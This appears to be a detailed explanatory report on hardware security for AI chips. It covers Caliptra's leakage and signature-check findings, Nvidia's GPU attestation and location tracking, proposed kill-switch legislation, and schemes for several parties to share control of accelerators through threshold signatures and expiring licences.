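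He then simulated the circuits on a computer and counted how many bits changed in each clock cycle, using 11,000 simulated traces. One set of runs (*A*) used a fixed secret and the other (*B*) used random secrets. The standard test for a difference between the two is

*t* = (mean*A* − mean*B*) / √( var*A*/*n*A + var*B*/*n*B )

where var is the variance and *n* the number of runs in each set. Evaluators usually treat a value beyond 4.5 in either direction as a leak. Saarinen's result reached 185.5 at the point where the circuit unpacks the secret key.

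That figure overstates the practical danger because a simulation has almost none of the noise of a real chip. Saarinen says that leakage does not necessarily give an attacker an efficient way to recover the key. Adams Bridge also moves many bits at once, which makes it harder to learn about any one of them.

He found a more direct problem in how Adams Bridge checks signatures. It returns a 64-byte value, which Caliptra's firmware has to compare with the first 64 bytes of the signature. If the signature is malformed, Adams Bridge stops early and returns 64 zero bytes. An attacker could therefore submit a malformed signature that begins with 64 zero bytes, and the two values would match for any message and any public key.

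Caliptra's developers had added a firmware check for such signatures in March 2025. When Saarinen reported the problem, they replied in May that they would also mention the check in the hardware documentation. Saarinen thinks an attacker might still get past the check with a well-timed glitch, but he could not test this because the firmware was unfinished. The attacker would also have to defeat the accompanying elliptic-curve signature to run forged firmware.

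Microsoft's designers have since reported better results. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that combines masking with shuffling, which varies the order of operations so that an attacker does not know which measurement belongs to which number. Their tests used up to a million power traces and found no first-order leakage (the kind visible without combining several measurements) in "critical datapaths". The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Saarinen tested an earlier release and found the largest leak while the key was being unpacked.

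Iskander and Kirah (2026) are less convinced. In *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, they calculate that the shuffling allows only 64 orders per layer of the computation, or 6 bits of uncertainty, compared with 296 bits for a completely random order. In their simulation, the part of the circuit containing the masked layer failed the leakage test, with a value of 13.18 after 10,000 runs.

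Their paper needs cautious reading. The first two versions reported that the same part had passed, and the third corrects this along with dozens of other claims. The new measurement also covers an unmasked layer, so the leak may come from there. Iskander and Kirah did not recover a key from the hardware. In a separate mathematical model of ML-KEM, the method for agreeing on encryption keys, they recovered every secret coefficient once the number of traces multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio reached 3,000. At the ratio of 0.0027 that they measured, this would take

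3,000 / 0.0027 ≈ 1.1 million traces

That is far more than the 10,000 in the first attack, but still within reach of a determined laboratory that has the chip.

All these researchers could work with the actual design because it was openly published, and at least one of their reports led to a change in the documentation. Firmware updates can fix some flaws in existing chips but cannot alter circuits, so an accelerator built with the first release of Adams Bridge would keep that release permanently.

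### Which chips contain Caliptra

Mains wrote in January 2026 that Caliptra was "seeing widespread adoption" in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, but he named no products. Vendors' statements suggest more limited adoption. In the table, "announced" means a vendor has publicly linked Caliptra to a type of product without identifying a chip on sale that contains it.

| Chip | Caliptra version | Mode | Status | Source |
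|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Unknown | Unknown | Announced | Google Cloud's September 2024 account of Titanium |
| Microsoft Maia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No mention in Microsoft's accounts of Maia 100 and 200 |
| Microsoft Cobalt | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No known statement |
| AMD processors | Unknown | Unknown | Announced | AMD's October 2024 post, cited by Saarinen |
| Nvidia processors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nvidia's launch statement names no chip |
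| Self-encrypting drives | 2.1 or later, for L.O.C.K. | Unknown | Announced | CHIPS Alliance |
| Axiado TCU | 1.0 | Passive | Shipping | Axiado |

Axiado makes server security processors rather than AI accelerators. It presents its chip with Caliptra as a product that data centres can buy. The chip contains first-generation Caliptra, which had only passive mode, so it must use that mode.

Google's statement is the most relevant to accelerators because it lists TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra helps verify. It does not specify a generation, so a TPU buyer cannot tell from it whether a particular machine has Caliptra, or whether Caliptra could block firmware on that machine or only record it.

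The AMD entry is based on the title of the company's post, *Addressing Security: Integrating Project Caliptra into AMD's Product Lineup*, which states an intention but does not name a processor. Saarinen used a slide credited to John Traver of AMD under the heading "Caliptra: Everywhere in 2026?", though such wide adoption in 2026 seems uncertain.

The drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped develop L.O.C.K., which suggests they plan to use it in their drives. The specification was still a release candidate in October 2025, when Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen (2025) presented *OCP LOCK Integration*.

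Microsoft said in 2025 that it had put its Integrated HSM, a separate chip, in all new Azure servers. The HSM's presence in a server does not show that the server's Maia or Cobalt processors contain Caliptra.

Nvidia helped found the Caliptra project. Paul Chou, Nvidia's director of platform architecture and security, said in 2022 that working with Caliptra would address "fundamental challenges" in securing confidential devices. Nvidia engineers were due to join an October 2026 panel on managing AI racks whose topics included Caliptra. None of this shows that an Nvidia accelerator contains the Caliptra block.

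Vendors may be silent about Caliptra partly because the trademark rules bar them from advertising its use until they pass the audit. Large customers could also push vendors to adopt it. After talking to engineers at the 2022 launch, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every computing, networking and storage-controller chip they bought from suppliers. Such a requirement would cover AMD's and Nvidia's accelerators, but neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have announced one.

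## How does Nvidia's single-vendor design work?

Nvidia designs the root of trust in its data-centre GPUs, signs their firmware, certifies each chip, and publishes the values customers check attestation reports against.

Nvidia's current chip generations are Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but the most detailed independent study covers the H100, from the earlier Hopper generation, Nvidia's first to support confidential computing. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how it operates by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip, then comparing what they saw with patents and talks, because Nvidia leaves the roles of its security processors largely undocumented. Nvidia does not appear to have published a fuller account of Rubin, so some of the details below may have changed.

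### Three processors and a driver package

Three small controllers inside the GPU share the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the next controller.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up the GPU and manages its resources.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) has sole access to the chip's identity key and, according to Nvidia's patents, signs the attestation reports.

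Even this division is uncertain, because an Nvidia talk attributes attestation to the FSP. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia has been moving jobs between controllers. They describe the H100's start-up as follows.

1. On boards that have one, a separate security controller made by Microchip checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own read-only code checks it too.
2. Nvidia's driver, which runs on the server's main processor, unpacks two pieces of GSP firmware into ordinary memory. It tells the FSP where to find the first piece and sends the hashes, public keys and signatures that go with it.
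3. The FSP copies the first piece into the GPU, checks Nvidia's signature and lets it run.
4. The first piece reserves some of the GPU's memory, copies the second piece into it and checks that as well.
5. The GSP runs the second piece, which manages the GPU from then on.

On Blackwell, the driver's code shows that the GSP can also start through SEC2.

This is secure boot with a single approver. The server's administrators can replace the files, but the GPU runs only files that Nvidia has signed.

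For confidential computing, the GPU works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Blackwell encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU, as well as the links between GPUs. The GPU has to decrypt data before computing with it, so a hardware firewall keeps the server's administrators out of the GPU's memory.

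### One attestation, step by step

A tenant who rents a Blackwell GPU may want proof of what the GPU is running before sending it a model's weights. A program inside the tenant's protected virtual machine, called the verifier, checks that proof.

1. The verifier generates a 32-byte random number and asks the GPU for a report that contains it, which rules out a replayed report.
2. It collects a chain of five certificates. Each of the first four vouches for the next:

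   Nvidia root → GPU model → provisioner → device identity → attestation key

The last two come from the GPU and the others from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's.
3. It checks the signatures in the chain and queries an Nvidia server to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It checks the signature on the report. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of something the GPU measured, such as firmware or a setting. The report also gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board.
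5. It downloads Nvidia's reference files for those two versions and checks that Nvidia signed them and has not revoked them.
6. It compares the measurements with the reference values.

If *m*ᵢ is the measurement in record *i*, and *G*ᵢ is the set of values that Nvidia allows there, the GPU passes only if

*m*ᵢ ∈ *G*ᵢ for every record *i* that the reference files mark as active.

The tenant can then put the GPU into its ready state and send the weights. The tenant also checks a separate report on the virtual machine, signed with Intel's or AMD's keys.

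The device identity key sits in the GPU's fuses from manufacture and never changes. The GPU derives the attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so changed firmware produces a different attestation key, as with Caliptra's keys.

Nvidia lists six kinds of measurement, including hardware settings, firmware and the GPU's state while running. The sixth is "signed opaque data", which it describes only as proprietary. A developer who had worked through the steps of an attestation still had to ask on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

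### Nvidia's verifier or the customer's

The comparison in the last step can happen on Nvidia's servers or elsewhere. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes a remote service and a local verifier. Two other arrangements exist for particular customers.

| Method | Who makes the comparison | Who supplies reference values and revocation status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Remote Attestation Service | Nvidia | Nvidia |
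| Local verifier | The customer | Nvidia |
| Intel Trust Authority, local option | Intel's verifier | Nvidia |
| Trust Outpost | Software on the customer's premises | Nvidia, with copies kept on site |

The remote service returns a signed token that other programs can check. Nvidia's documentation labels this option *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Customers who use it don't have to maintain their own verifier, but they have to accept Nvidia's verdict on its own chip. Nvidia says the service runs in an attested enclave, a small trusted execution environment. An error message in Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* mentions a missing "Nitro Attestation Document", which suggests that the enclave runs on Amazon's Nitro system.

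Local verification gives the customer control over the comparison but not over the data it uses. Intel says even its local option depends on Nvidia for every reference file and for certificate status. Trust Outpost stores copies of this data, so it can serve sites with no internet connection. But customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use Trust Outpost, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

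Nvidia also decides who can reach its servers. It announced that from 15 August 2025 customers would need an account key for the attestation, reference-value and revocation services. If Nvidia refused a customer a key, that customer's GPUs would keep working, but the customer could not complete a fresh attestation without saved copies of the data. Nvidia collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity from users of the services, so it learns which chips are being checked and roughly where the requests come from.

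### Who holds the four powers

Nvidia alone approves firmware. Its public documents on GPU attestation and confidential computing describe no way for an owner to add a signing key, although two Nvidia engineers, Hillier and Zhang, wrote the Open Compute Project's scheme for adding one. Nvidia does not appear to have said how many of its employees must take part in signing a firmware release.

An owner can refuse an update, at least for a while. The GSP's firmware normally comes with the driver, and the owner or tenant decides when to install a new driver. But Nvidia can revoke the reference file for an old version. In its troubleshooting guide, Nvidia tells affected users that the driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable" and that they must switch to another version. The GPU would still compute with the old version but would fail attestation, which matters a great deal to a cloud company whose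 tenants require the GPU to pass.

Nvidia also issues the identities, through a certificate authority called Device Identity Services. Nvidia's remote service rejects any certificate chain that doesn't lead back to this authority. An owner could keep a list of its GPUs' device certificates and reject all others, which would stop someone with a forged certificate from passing off a new device as one of those GPUs. But the owner could not replace Nvidia's certificate with its own. Caliptra's field entropy gives owners more protection here.

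Customers have more control over judging attestations than over any other part of the design. With the local verifier, they can set stricter conditions than Nvidia's, such as accepting only one driver version that they have tested. But to approve firmware that Nvidia has not listed, a customer would have to write its own rules and do without Nvidia's signed reference values.

Nvidia and the machine's operator split the power to revoke or disable a GPU. Nvidia can revoke the GPU's certificate, and its guide then recommends that the user stop using the device and find a replacement, but the documented process sends no command to the chip. The operator can turn the machine off at any time. Nvidia promises secrecy and integrity for confidential computing, but does not try to keep a GPU available to a tenant when the operator wants to stop it.

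### Nvidia's position on kill switches

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Some policymakers and commentators had proposed hardware controls that could disable a GPU remotely without its user's consent. Reber replied that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, some US lawmakers wanted such controls, and Chinese officials alleged that the chips already contained them.

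The documented design is consistent with the denial, but outsiders cannot confirm the denial because the firmware that could contain a kill switch is closed. Nvidia could also add one in a later signed release, though customers would have to install that release first, and Nvidia would risk losing many of them if anyone noticed.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia prefers software that the customer installs. When it announced a monitoring service in 2025, it said the service was opt-in, read-only and unable to change how a GPU works. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free and generally available.

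A small program on each server sends data on temperature, power, errors and use to Nvidia's cloud. It also requests attestation evidence from each GPU and has Nvidia's remote service check it daily or on demand. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. Attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper, so the service can monitor the health of many older GPUs without being able to verify their integrity.

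The service can also indicate which country a chip is in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it judges location from server data and communication delays. Delay is useful evidence because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply takes a time *t* to come back from a chip, the chip's distance *d* from the server that asked can be at most

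*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip is then within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Cables and computers add delays of their own, so a slow reply proves little. An operator can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer.

This reasoning holds only if the reply comes from the chip itself. If an ordinary program on the server could answer, a smuggler might leave a small computer in Singapore to reply on behalf of GPUs in Shenzhen. Signing the reply with the GPU's own key would prevent this. Nvidia has not said clearly whether the location check uses signed replies, and it does not list location among the items measured for attestation.

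Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for some cloud providers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. They must use it to prove the identity and location of their GPUs when the US export-control agency audits them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that this affects Nvidia's partners with businesses in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

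The tool covered just over 100,000 GPUs when it was announced, a small part of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Nothing in the announcement suggests that a GPU would stop working if its operator removed the tool. Nvidia also inspects customers' sites after delivery, and its leverage appears to be commercial, since it can withhold partner status or future chips. That leverage is weaker against a buyer who intends to smuggle one shipment and never order again.

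### What Congress might require

A bipartisan group in the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make companies verify where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves. Only the last would need anything like Fleet Intelligence's location check. The 2025 press report quoted by Slashdot said the bill also left open the possibility of further measures, including remote kill switches.

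The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do it. According to Foster, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for a software check.

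The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which President Trump would find hard to veto. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had revived such efforts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

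On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. In his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. The statement does not mention kill switches. If Congress required signals from every exported chip, Nvidia would have a continuing duty to locate chips it no longer owns. A duty to disable them would go much further, because it would give Nvidia, and anyone who could give Nvidia orders, a power that the documented design leaves with the operator.

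### The case for one vendor

A single vendor makes it clear who is responsible. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to one security team at Nvidia, which can fix a flaw for every customer by releasing a new driver. A regulator that wants location checks can negotiate with one company instead of dozens.

Verification is also simpler because a tenant can rent Nvidia GPUs from several clouds and check them all with the same tools, root certificate and source of reference values. Amazon's public documents describe no comparable way to check the firmware inside a Trainium chip. Because Nvidia supplies so much of the market, one set of rules covers a large share of the world's AI computing power.

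In most clouds, Nvidia signs the GPU's report and a different company runs the machine. To deceive a tenant about the GPU's firmware, the cloud company would therefore have to break the GPU's protections or get Nvidia's help. When a TPU or Trainium chip runs in its designer's own data centre, one company does both.

### The case against

The same concentration means that one stolen key or one order could affect a very large number of machines. Attestation should still expose firmware signed with a stolen key, unless the thief could also sign reference values. Malware authors have already used a leaked Nvidia certificate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. That certificate was used to sign drivers rather than GPU firmware, but the leak shows that Nvidia's signing keys can get out.

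A government could also pressure Nvidia to sign altered firmware or revoke a foreign customer's certificates. No owner, cloud company or foreign government holds a key that could block this. Nvidia denies that its chips have kill switches, but customers outside the United States have to rely on the word of a company that must obey US law.

Unintentional mistakes by Nvidia can also affect many customers. Nvidia introduced a repair for some Hopper GPUs that burns fuses to permanently switch off faulty memory channels. The repaired GPUs worked normally, but the repair changed their measurements. Nvidia acknowledged in an advisory that this could make genuine GPUs fail attestation with drivers from r550.0 to r550.90.12. Customers had no other authority that could certify the repaired chips as sound.

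The most serious complaint is that outsiders cannot fully inspect the design. Nvidia has published the source code of its driver's kernel modules, its attestation tools and the Fleet Intelligence program, all of which run on the server rather than inside the GPU. The GPU's firmware and circuits remain closed, as do parts of CUDA, the software that programmers use to run work on the GPU.

Gu and colleagues tested what outsiders can learn without that code. Their program took about 4.2 million readings of the H100's control registers through the main connection to the server. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the readings were zero, so the firewall hides nearly everything. But 1,042 fields still returned values, and the researchers could not tell what most of them were for. They asked Nvidia to explain why the fields need to stay visible.

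They also recorded the commands that pass between the driver and the GSP. Nvidia encrypts the contents of each command but leaves most of the surrounding information readable. Someone who controls the server could follow what the GPU was doing, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. These tests used a single H100, so they do not show whether Blackwell or Rubin has the same weaknesses. The researchers could not determine whether the path that carries CUDA's own traffic protects its secrecy or integrity, because the software is closed.

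## How could several parties share control of one chip?

Nvidia alone decides which firmware its GPUs accept. A Caliptra chip can require an owner's signature as well as its vendor's, and researchers have proposed chips that several companies or governments would control together. Most of these proposed chips have not been built. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and put multiparty control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", noting that no prototype existed.

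### The published proposals

Much of the early work appeared in 2024. According to Ansari, Sastry and colleagues described a system in which a training run starts only after every required party has signed it, and Belfield proposed the same for large runs. The idea resembles the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. Any of those parties could stop a run before it began, but nobody appears to have designed the hardware that would check their signatures.

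Other early proposals start from licences. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, described a GPU that drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences, and the GPU's firmware would check them. Petrie designed a version that is harder to remove, with thousands of small security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block switches off a piece of essential circuitry when its allowance runs out. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the total is

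10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Either design could work with a single licence issuer, and would become shared control only if several parties had to sign each licence.

The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned three linked reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor, which could report on the accelerator's work or block it. Breaking into the enclosure would wipe the chips' keys and might also blow fuses that permanently disable the accelerator. The paper suggests building the guarantee processor from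 an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that countries that distrust each other can all inspect it.

The keys to a FlexHEG chip could belong to its owner alone, to a quorum of states, or to anyone in between. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, whose public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. The basic arrangement has three rules:

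- Every approver must sign new firmware, which contains the rules for using the chip.
- Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then locks.
- A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

Without the last rule, one approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything. But the rule also means that even after all the approvers agree on stricter firmware, a group large enough to extend the old version could secretly do so for chips in a hidden data centre. A possible remedy is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions.

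The same report doubts that chips that enforce rules would make a treaty more stable than chips that only report what they do. Its model has two rival powers, and cheating first pays only if

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* > 1

where *W* is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the treaty, *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first cheater wins. If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, cheating pays only when *p* exceeds 74%. With chips that only report, the rival can respond as soon as it detects the cheating, which keeps *p* near 50%. With enforcing chips, a state that secretly learns to defeat the lock gains a bigger lead, because its rival's chips stay locked. The numbers are guesses, but the argument is a serious objection to giving several governments a hard lock on each other's chips.

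Work published in 2026 has mostly sorted and compared these ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates authorisation (approving what a chip will run) from monitoring chips and auditing past training runs. It assumes that governments would first gather the chips into monitored facilities. Ansari lists questions that multiparty approval leaves open, including who chooses the signatories and what happens when one doesn't respond. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) had already argued for simpler measures alongside FlexHEG, such as offline licences and limits on which chips can exchange data at high speed.

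### Three routes to a two-of-three rule

Suppose a chip maker, a data-centre company and an outside body, such as an international inspectorate, want any two of them to be able to approve what a chip runs. Let *m*, *d* and *b* stand for their approvals.

The chip could check a separate signature from each of the three parties. Caliptra does this for a vendor and an owner, but its rule is "*m* and *d*", which doesn't include the outside body. Hillier and Zhang considered a third signature, for tenants, but left it out of the current version of their specification.

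A new root of trust could count signatures instead. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for this. The chip hashes the new firmware and checks the signatures that came with it, ignoring unknown signers and duplicates. It accepts the firmware once it has found the required number of valid signatures. The counting program needs the same protection as everything else, because a party that could replace it without the others' approval could also remove the rule. Separate signatures have the advantage of showing who approved each release.

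The parties could also split one private key so that any two of them can sign together and nobody holds the whole key. The result is an ordinary signature, so this works with Caliptra as it is. Hillier and Zhang expect a signing service outside the chip to handle any agreement among several parties about what the owner's key signs. With the key split, the parties do not have to trust whoever runs that service.

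It matters which key they split. If they split only the owner's key, the chip maker still has to sign Caliptra's own firmware as the vendor, and the rule becomes

*m* and (*d* or *b*)

which gives the maker a veto. For a true two-of-three rule, they would have to split the vendor's key as well, before the factory burns its hash into the fuses. Splitting the owner's keys is enough for the accelerator's other firmware if the vendor has waived its signature there. In both cases the parties would also need to split or remove the vendor's override key, or the maker could use it to erase the shared owner key.

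The remaining option is for each party to run its own verifier and control something the machine needs, such as a share of the key that decrypts a model's weights. With three parties, the machine sends an attestation report to all three verifiers. Each verifier that accepts the report encrypts its share so that only that chip can read it, and the chip can rebuild the key once it has two shares. The verifiers could control access to a network in a similar way.

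Existing proposals contain most of the parts needed for shared control. Petrie and colleagues would encrypt weights so that only chosen devices can decrypt them. Hillier and Zhang describe an owner's verifier that admits a chip to service only if it has the right key and firmware. Dividing that decision among three verifiers would be a modest extension. However, the verifiers would control only what they can withhold. Anyone with an unencrypted copy of the weights can load it without their approval, and the chip can still run other models.

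### Acting alone, colluding and refusing

The table compares the routes with Caliptra's existing rule. In the last column, the maker alone signs the firmware, as Nvidia does.

| Event | Caliptra's rule: maker and company both sign | Two of three, with counted signatures or split keys | Two of three verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party acts alone | Neither signer can approve firmware; the outside body has no key | Nobody can approve firmware | The maker can sign altered firmware but cannot unlock the weights for it |
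| Two collude | The maker and the company can approve anything | Any two can approve anything | Any two can unlock the weights for a machine with altered firmware |
| One refuses to approve an urgent security fix | The maker or the company can block it | The other two can approve it | The other two can accept it, unless the maker refuses to sign it |

A two-of-three rule gives the outside body little protection if the maker and the company work together, and as business partners they may be the likeliest pair to do so. More generally, if a rule requires *k* approvals from *n* parties, then

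*k* parties can approve a change, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block one.

No single signing threshold lets the outside body block a malicious update alone while preventing any one party from holding up an urgent fix. Under a two-of-three rule, blocking an update takes two parties. If all three must sign, any one party can block any update, including an urgent fix.

Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need signatures from a large majority of the parties, while adjusting a number within a set range might need fewer. A chip can easily check that a number is within range, but it can't check whether a new program only repairs a flaw. The parties would have to require the large majority for urgent fixes too, or accept that two of them could install other changes by presenting them as fixes.

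Someone also has to write the fix. If the maker keeps its source code secret and refuses to help, the other two parties have nothing to sign. Caliptra's code is public, so outsiders could repair its firmware, but not necessarily the firmware of the accelerator around it.

The data-centre company can also resist by not installing an approved fix. Signature rules do not prevent this, because the old firmware also has valid signatures. Verifiers can respond by refusing to unlock weights for the old version. Parties that want to control both the firmware and its installation would therefore probably combine a signature rule with verifiers or with the expiring licences described below.

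### How a group signs with one key

Splitting a key relies on a method called Shamir sharing. To divide a secret number *s* among three parties so that any two can recover it, pick a random number *a* and give party *x* the share

share(*x*) = *s* + *a* × *x* (mod *q*)

where "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *q*. If *s* is 7, *a* is 5 and *q* is 13, the shares are 12, 4 and 9. The first two parties can recover the secret by computing

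2 × 12 − 4 = 20 = 7 (mod 13)

A party with only one share learns nothing about *s*, because any value of *s* is consistent with that share. With real keys, which use very large numbers, the parties sign without ever bringing their shares together. Each party uses its share to compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature. Cryptographers call this a threshold signature.

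Caliptra accepts three signature methods on firmware, and ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves, is the easiest for several parties to share. Its formula multiplies two secrets, the key and a one-time random number, so the parties have to exchange messages to compute the product without revealing either secret. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, describes the threshold versions of ECDSA as mature.

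ML-DSA is harder. In simplified form, a signer picks a random mask *y* and computes

*z* = *y* + *c* × *s*

where *s* is part of the private key and *c* depends on the message. If *z* or certain related values fall outside set limits, publishing the result could leak information about the key, so the signer discards it and tries again. In a group, the parties must agree to discard an attempt without showing it to one another.

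Celi and colleagues solve this for up to six parties. Each party checks its own contribution before revealing it, and the group runs several attempts in parallel so that one is likely to succeed. Unmodified ML-DSA verifiers accept the resulting signatures, so a Caliptra chip should too. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the algorithm, each party exchanges an average of 21 to 1,050 kilobytes per signature, and an attempt takes less than a second even between continents. Caliptra uses the largest version, ML-DSA-87, which will probably need more data and time, but firmware teams sign so rarely that this hardly matters.

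The method can also split an existing key, which would suit chips that have left the factory with a key hash in their fuses. But whoever held the whole key may have kept a copy, so parties that distrust one another should use Celi and colleagues' alternative, in which the group generates the key in pieces and nobody ever has all of it.

Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, remove the limit on the number of parties. Their scheme leaks a little information with each signature, so they require a new key after about 2¹⁴, or 16,384, signatures. That is plenty for firmware, though a new key also means a new hash in the chip. One version needs a trusted execution environment, which all the parties would have to trust. The other needs a committee of 2*T* − 1 members if *T* parties are enough to sign. With a two-of-three rule,

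2 × 2 − 1 = 3

so the committee includes everyone, and a party that refused to take part could presumably stall an urgent fix.

Threshold ML-DSA therefore works, but it is new. Silence Laboratories' *Pebble*, a post about a competing scheme, calls the method of Celi and colleagues efficient enough for many deployments but objects that its security proof relies on "a few assumptions and heuristics". NIST is collecting threshold schemes and held its third round of preview talks in autumn 2026. The entries include at least seven for ECDSA and three for ML-DSA. Full submissions are still to come, and as of November NIST had not confirmed their deadlines. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Teixeira D'Aguiar Norton Brandao and Peralta, 2026) says that public analysis will follow, then a report that may recommend further steps. An official standard is probably years away and may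 never be issued.

LMS, the hash-based option, looks like the least convenient to share. Hash functions lack the arithmetic structure that lets parties add up partial signatures. The group must also track which one-time keys it has used, because signing two messages with the same key could let an attacker forge a signature on a third. NIST's list contains two hash-based threshold schemes, Haystack and TALH, both at the preview stage.

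Caliptra requires both an elliptic-curve (ECDSA) and a quantum-resistant (ML-DSA) signature from each signer. The three parties could therefore start sooner by splitting the ECDSA key with mature methods and giving each party a complete copy of the ML-DSA key. Each party could then produce the ML-DSA signature alone but would need another party's help to produce the ECDSA signature. This protection would last until one of the parties had a quantum computer that could work out the ECDSA key.

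### Approving firmware does not approve its use

All the signature schemes above control what a chip loads when it starts. The firmware then runs any program the operator sends it. A chip whose firmware all three parties approved will train a weather model or a model for designing weapons, even if it restarts between the two jobs. Verifiers have somewhat more control over use because they can withhold a particular model's weights, but they do not control what somebody does with the model once it is running. They also have nothing to withhold when a developer trains a new model from scratch.

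Expiring licences would let the parties decide whether a chip keeps running. Petrie and Aarne describe a chip that works only if

*t* ≤ *t*(expiry) and *v* ≥ *v*(minimum)

where *t* is the current time, *v* is the firmware version, and the licence sets both limits. If two of the three parties had to sign a new licence every three months, the data-centre company could no longer ignore a security fix for longer than that. Two parties could also shut the chips down by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues call an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner can block any signal that tells a chip to stop.

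Shorter licences give the parties quicker control but are more work for the operator, especially in data centres with no internet connection. The chip needs a clock that the operator can't tamper with. It could instead count its own processing cycles, but an operator could then leave chips idle and save their allowance for later.

A licence of this kind still permits any workload until it expires. Metering would add a limit on how much computing goes into one model, but counting correctly across thousands of chips is difficult. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip keep a separate count for every chip whose work fed into its data. A list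 of counts for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

A developer could try to cheat by stopping at the limit and feeding the half-trained model into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose holding back unexplained data for months. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take at least 30 months.

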